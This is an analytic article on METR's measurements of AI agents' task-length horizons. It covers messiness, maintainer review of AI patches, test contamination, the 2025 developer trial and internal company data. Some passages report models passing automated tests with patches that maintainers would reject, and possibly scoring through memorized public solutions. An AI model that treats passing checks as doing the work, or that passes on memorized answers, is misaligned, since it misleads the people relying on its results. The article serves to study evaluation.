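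Research papers are far from the kind of work in the suite, and this rule is a poor guide to them. A paper with 9 points is about six points above the average task, which would cut a model's horizon about 64-fold. For o3, the horizon would fall from 110 minutes to less than two. At 15 points it would fall to under two seconds, an absurd result that would make o3 no better than GPT-2. The rule comes from tasks with at most 8 points, and there is no reason to expect it to hold at 15.

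Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the features with the weaknesses of current models in mind, so the score is partly a list of things that models found hard in early 2025. It probably exaggerates how much messiness itself hurts a model, and each point could have a smaller effect as developers fix those weaknesses.

METR also divided the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, and found that models had improved at about the same pace on both. Progress on the messier half showed no sign of leveling off. This result is a little stronger because METR chose messiness features that the latest models still struggled with, which should have made recent progress on messy tasks look slower.

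The test could still have missed a modest difference in pace. Models before GPT-4 failed almost every HCAST task, so the comparison effectively covers only the two years from 2023 to early 2025. If horizons had doubled every eight months on the messier half and every seven on the tidier half, the messier half would have fallen 0.4 of a doubling behind in that time. Its horizon would have been about a quarter shorter than if it had kept pace, a small difference given that METR's estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. Both halves also contain only tasks that a program can score, so the test does not cover the most important item on METR's list.

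### Renaming the files

A task that is messy for a person may not be messy for a model. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues renamed files that people and models had to work with. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

With a typical slope of 0.87, METR's formula predicts that making a task 2.2 times as long would lower o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%. Instead, the rate rose to 50%. The rise could be partly luck, but there is no sign of the expected fall. A plausible explanation is that people rely on file names to find their way around, whereas a model can read many files quickly.

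The experiment shows that a model's measured horizon can grow without any improvement in the model. If METR made all its tasks untidy in this particular way, the recorded human times would more than double, and o1 would get credit for completing longer tasks. The 16 features lower horizons on average, but not everything that makes work tedious for people has that effect.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

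A program usually scores code by running tests, which METR calls algorithmic scoring. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the work as a whole is usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories, using a single language model from early 2025.

METR (2025) spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly those about testing its work and submitting it properly. METR then picked one run at random for each task and had a person judge whether the project could merge the result without substantial further work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, including missing core functionality and inadequate tests, and METR compared their verdicts with the results of the reference tests.

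The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was of poor quality. The study had 18 tasks with one run on each, so a single task changes the result by more than five percentage points. The results are enough to show that the problem is common, but not how common. METR's own staff also reviewed the work, without the safeguards that METR used later.

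METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March, using SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) covering 95 issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 repositories. The patches came from five models, ranging from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

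The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give a reason when they rejected one. They did not have their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore any tests missing from the patches, which favored the models.

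Experienced reviewers disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all the issues, including those where a model failed the tests, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's intervals do not include that uncertainty. If the true rate were between 55% and 81%, the gap would still be about 18 to 30 points.

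The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its patches did not actually fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

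The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it, so METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. A user who spends a few minutes telling an agent what is wrong with its patch may therefore lose much less than the 24 points.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a pull request often check for one specific change and reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. On these repositories, the tests passed many more bad patches than they rejected good ones.

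### What this does to a horizon

METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how stricter scoring would change a time horizon. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues on average, and a gap of 24 points puts their success rate with maintainers at about 32%, which cuts their odds of success by a factor of about 2.7. With a slope of 0.87, the horizon would be about a third as long. With a slope of 0.6, which is closer to the newest models', it would be about a fifth as long. If horizons double every 110 days, an AI would reach any given horizon six to nine months later under the stricter scoring.

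This estimate applies to only part of METR's suite, because nobody has to maintain the code from a capture-the-flag exercise, and the only goal in RE-Bench tasks is a better numerical result. Holistic scoring matters most for the software engineering tasks, especially large ones. The human-written patches in the March study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August 2025 study. Longer patches give reviewers more to object to, so the penalty could well be greater on the long tasks that determine the horizons of current models.

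METR would also have to change the human times. Its baseliners only had to reach the program's target score, so some of their solutions would presumably fail a maintainer's review too. If METR required mergeable work from everyone, people would take longer and the recorded task lengths would rise. A model would then get credit for a longer task when it passed, which would offset some of the fall in its horizon. Nobody can calculate how much without timing people again under the new rule.

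### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Some of the most important work in AI research lacks the definite problem that a maintainer can compare a patch with. Newsroom America describes two tasks of this kind from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, both relevant to whether AI could automate AI research.

In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff are well placed to judge them. The task requires choosing something worth measuring and anticipating how a test could go wrong. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

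However, METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful. Either a design can clear the bar without being useful, or a qualification was dropped in the retelling. On both accounts, the best models are far less impressive at designing evaluations than a horizon of a work week would suggest.

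In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task requires only a verdict, so skill at writing code or running long projects is of little help. The model has to tell a good argument from one that only sounds good, as a researcher does when reading a paper or choosing between two proposals.

Neither result gives a time horizon. "Borderline above the bar" is a point on a scale, but the size of the steps between points is unknown. If a model moves from clearly below the bar to just above it in a year, nobody can say whether its time horizon doubled once or five times.

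Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

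### The level of the trend or its slope

Messy work could differ from METR's tasks in either of two ways. Models might be a fixed distance behind on it, or they might be falling further behind. In terms of the horizon, this is:

log₂(horizon on messy tasks) = log₂(horizon on tidy tasks) − k × m

Here m is the number of extra messiness points and k is the number of doublings of the time horizon lost per point, which was about one in METR's data. If k is the same for every model, the trend line for messy tasks is below the line for tidy ones and parallel to it. If k is larger for newer models, it is also flatter.

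There is good evidence that the level is lower. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, and maintainers rejected much of the code that passed the tests. Comparing the messier and tidier tasks suggests that k stayed about the same up to early 2025, at least for tasks with up to 8 points.

Of METR's tests, only the merge study found any sign of a flatter slope, and METR calls this evidence weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. The table shows how much this difference depends on the data, with standard errors in brackets. A positive figure in the last column means test scores rose faster.

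| Version of the comparison | Gap in level, points | Gap in yearly improvement, points |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without adjusting for the human patches | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |

The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is large in every row, while the gap in yearly improvement ranges from strongly positive to negative. Measuring the gap in yearly improvement in percentage points also makes it look larger than it is. If the maintainers' stricter standard divided every model's odds of success by 2.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would fall from 32% (30 of the 95 issues) to 14%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 66% (63 issues) to 42%. The test score rises 35 points from the first model to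 the second, but the maintainers' score would rise only 27, even though the penalty is the same for both. Over the 15 months between the models, that difference comes to nearly six points a year, more than half of the gap METR found. The rest is smaller than the standard error.

The best argument for a flatter slope concerns how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check thousands of attempts, and badly when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to such work. If so, the messiness test could not have detected it, because METR drew both halves from tasks that a program scores, and most of the models were released before the acceleration.

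Kwa and colleagues found little evidence that time horizons grow more slowly on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried, but they did not rule out meaningfully slower growth on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. Their conclusion still fits the evidence. METR's data support shorter time horizons on messy work, but provide almost no evidence about how fast horizons grow on work that only a person can judge.

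The answer makes a large difference to forecasts. On a job six messiness points above METR's average task, a model's horizon is about 64 times shorter. If the two lines are parallel and horizons double every 110 days, then in about 22 months models will be as good at this job as they are now at METR's tasks. If horizons on messy work double only every 165 days, it will take about 33 months, and after two years the gap will have grown from 64-fold to about 300-fold.

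## What the trend says about real work

People who expect AI to take over long projects soon often cite METR's chart. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. AI agents complete tasks of a certain length in METR's suite, now about a work week.
2. The tasks in the suite stand for real work.
3. The length will keep doubling every few months.
4. AI will therefore soon automate projects that take people months or years.

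*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January 2026 revision, takes the faster trend to suggest a median of three years until AGI. The AI Futures Project's first *AI 2027* scenario also measured progress on a METR-style scale. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the scenario had AI completing tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. Second Thoughts, however, read the original paper in 2025 mainly as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

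Some criticisms imply that the trend line is too high, some cast doubt on its slope, and some concern only what people infer from METR's results.

### Passing a task and knowing the answer

"Complete" in the first step means passing a program's check half the time. Witkin adds that models may pass some tasks because they remember the solutions, which would raise their scores without making them better at the work. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin also checked 35 of the original suite's 46 HCAST families against METR's own list of contamination risks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions.

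When METR left out the tasks it counts as public, most horizons barely changed. But that test removed only 18% of the HCAST tasks, while 31% of the task families Witkin checked had public solutions, so it may have missed some. Memorized answers would mainly raise the trend line, but they would also steepen it if newer models have seen more of the solutions than older ones.

### Contrived tasks

Witkin's broader complaint is that the tasks are contrived. METR listed the main differences from real work in its paper, so the dispute is over how much they matter. No model in the paper passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result.

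A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks are, though. HCAST tasks last up to 30 hours, so a model with a one-hour horizon would fail many of them however tidy they were. The rate of improvement is more relevant to the trend, and models improved at about the same pace on both halves.

Lee points out that tasks in a real workplace are often connected, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether they were done well. This limits what the suite can contain, because METR would struggle to time a task that nobody can agree is finished. Marcus objects to reading the chart as a measure of general intelligence. He doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen and discuss its plot sensibly. He also points out that a software engineer's real job may be overseeing projects for months or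 years.

The tasks might also distort the slope, because developers can train models on the kind of work that a program can grade. Kwa, the paper's lead author, writes in a January 2026 note published by METR that it can avoid overestimating models' performance on real work only if it builds more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, which is hard.

### The developer trial of 2025

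METR has also studied real work directly. In an early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster.

The trial's result doesn't contradict the chart. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of about an hour, but that is the time a newcomer would need, and the people who maintain a project can be many times faster. A developer who could fix something in ten minutes might easily spend longer than that explaining it to a model and checking the result. The trial is strong evidence that horizons based on newcomers' times overstate how much time a model can save an expert. Since it covers only one period, it provides no evidence about the slope of the trend.

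METR's first experiment is also out of date. METR started a second one later in 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back some tasks. This probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and METR considers the results unreliable. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much. It has since explored other methods, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

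### Short horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's case uses data on the tasks that researchers at AI companies give their agents. OpenAI published success rates by task length in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. From these data, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

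He compares these with estimates based on the models' ECI scores. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five additional ECI points. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the horizon there, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the horizon there. These are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the horizon at OpenAI.

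The companies' horizons and METR's also measure different things. OpenAI described its method in its September post:

| | METR | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR's staff, in advance | Researchers, in the course of their work |
| Task length | Newcomers' times, or an expert's estimate | An estimate of the time a human would take |
| Who judges success | A program | An AI agent that classifies the outcome |
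| Unclear outcomes | Every run counts as a pass or a fail | Left out |
| Human help | None | Allowed |

In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR's agents get no such help, so OpenAI's success rates may be too high to compare with METR's, and the real gap may be wider than Naam's figures suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November successes as achieved without human intervention. Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology by then, so the September and November figures may not be comparable either.

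Differences in how human times are estimated could explain much of the gap in the other direction. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the person it imagines doing each task already knows the project. If that person does, METR would record much longer times for the same work. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and argues that the gaps are larger. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or six to seven months of progress if horizons double every 110 days.

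An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's October success rates, gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and a slope of 0.66. An agent with those values has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If one request in ten were impossible, its measured 80% horizon would be about 6 minutes. If one in four were impossible, it would never reach 80% at any length. Naam's adjustment is therefore necessary, though he says its uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

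### Slower growth at 80% success

Naam's more important claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. If so, the gap is widening and waiting a year or two would not close it. Google published figures for only one period, so the claim depends on OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to eight hours show something similar. Fitting METR's formula to the March and October rates gives an 80% horizon that grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon:

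| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 19 months is a rough figure because the 80% horizons are extrapolated from much longer tasks, but METR's own estimates showed the same lag during 2025. The slow growth also contrasts with OpenAI's benchmark results. OpenAI's version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have doubled every 3.7 months.

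A change in the tasks that researchers delegate could produce either pattern. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from what researchers chose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The success rate will rise as researchers learn what agents are good at, but fall as they trust agents with harder work. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level tasks more often. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

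Naam has good evidence that agents inside AI companies, at 80% success, handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart would lead most readers to expect. His evidence on how fast task length is growing is weaker, because it covers a few months at one company with a changing mix of tasks, but it is some of the only evidence from real work.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Other evidence suggests that the trend is holding or even speeding up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. METR's doubling time of 110 days in November 2026 does not show a slowdown yet. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly underestimated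 it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

On 5 November 2026, METR reported a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, based on an 11-week investigation. Its researchers saw internal benchmark scores, training data and records of computing use, and held about 15 interviews.

The figure is based on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so it refers to points per year, and nobody timed people on the tasks. In a summary quoted by thezvi, METR limits the conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and says it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The result supports the premise that the trend will hold on work that is easy to score, but not the premise that the suite represents real work.

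METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR says such reports are hard to interpret, and the developers in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

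A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the work as a whole would take about half as long. METR also heard that AI was mainly assisting people rather than working autonomously. Anthropic could therefore be speeding up even if its agents rarely completed long research tasks alone, so Naam's short horizons and METR's fast progress could both be right.

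Outsiders can't check most of METR's explanation. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also denied a small number of requests for data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with OpenAI's openness. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so spending on other things may have contributed.

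Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic did not believe in August that it had reached this point. METR's estimate puts it roughly there.

### From tasks to projects

Even if agents could do every task on METR's list and the trend continued, long projects would not necessarily be automated. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this argument about an Anthropic chart that shows AI leading a growing share of the company's research tasks. He argues that handing over a task is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process or speeding up progress. He expects AI to take over the work people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the essential work in between,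 which is hard to formalize.

Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He admits that this doesn't guarantee other work will follow the same pattern. Still, METR's suite contains only tasks that somebody has already specified, so a longer horizon doesn't show that AI can specify tasks itself.

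OpenAI's experience so far fits this picture and shows that agents can be very valuable without being able to run a project. In October, its median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred its latest model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But the researchers who built its recent models say that people supplied nearly all the central ideas, although some pretraining researchers credited Codex with important insights.

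### Which objections change what

| Objection | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Models may know public solutions | Lowers it somewhat | Small, if any |
| Tasks are contrived | Lowers it, perhaps a lot | Unknown for work that a program can't score |
| Insiders are much faster than newcomers | Lowers it 5- to 18-fold on METR's own code | Little evidence either way |
| Companies can train on gradable tasks | Lowers it for other work | Could make the chart too steep |
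| Agents do worse on research tasks inside companies | Lowers it 15-fold or more at 80% success, before allowing for insiders' speed | Possibly flatter at 80%, from one company's data |
| Software is only one kind of work | None | None |
| Tasks are not projects | None | None |

The last two objections are only to how the public interprets METR's numbers. METR is partly responsible for that interpretation. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the 2025 paper for its care but complained that METR's blog and tweets left out the paper's qualifications. Witkin objects to the blog's phrase "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", which leaves out both the 50% threshold and the kind of task.

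Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon make up for a lower level, so his case against the forecasts depends mostly on the growth rate.

### What Kwa stands by

Kwa wrote his note because he thought many people overstated the precision of METR's measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. He had no idea, for example, whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

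He also rejects the idea that a model with a horizon of X hours can take over tasks shorter than X. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are harmful and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double automation, since a better model may fail less often but in more complicated ways. If one agent needs ten corrections of five minutes each and its successor needs five of ten minutes each, the user spends 50 minutes either way. To estimate the gain in research speed from a horizon, somebody would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

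Kwa is most doubtful about horizons of months or years. All METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, while most projects of that length require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone, and METR had no tasks for testing which. Forecasts also depend heavily on whether each doubling comes faster than the last. In the AI Futures model, changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

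He still defends the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, and its use in projecting when AI will reach a one-month horizon, which he put at 2030. He considers these more important than any single model's horizon. The longest tasks in the suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even errors that grow with task length should not change the long-run doubling time much.

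The same note reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, doubling every three and a half months, so Kwa's defense applies to a slower trend than the one people now extrapolate. He concedes that the recent trend is less secure. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimated lengths for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low.
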